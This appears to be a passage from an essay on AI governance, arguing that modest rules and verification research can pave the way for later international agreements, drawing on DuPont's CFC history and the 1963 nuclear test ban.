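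A rule that leading companies already meet can still constrain their competitors, and it can make a stricter rule easier to pass later, as in policy sequencing. Incident reports, for example, give legislators evidence. Within a few years, DuPont went from accepting a modest limit on CFCs to accepting a ban, but it expected to sell the replacement. An AI company that had to withhold its best model would have nothing of equal value to sell instead.

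The most serious objection to the case for international agreements is that rivalry between states matters more than the cost or quality of tools. A government that thinks powerful AI will decide a future war may refuse any limit, even one that is easy to verify. Verification helps a treaty's members detect cheating, which they must do before they can punish it, but it does little to bring in a country that gains more by staying out.

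The test ban partly supports the reply that rivals can still agree. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders more willing to compromise, and within a year they had a treaty covering the tests they could already detect. Their governments had been discussing monitoring for five years by then, so they could move quickly when the politics changed. Verification research on AI could help in the same way even if no agreement is close, because a government that wants one after a crisis may not have ten years to wait for the tools to be developed.
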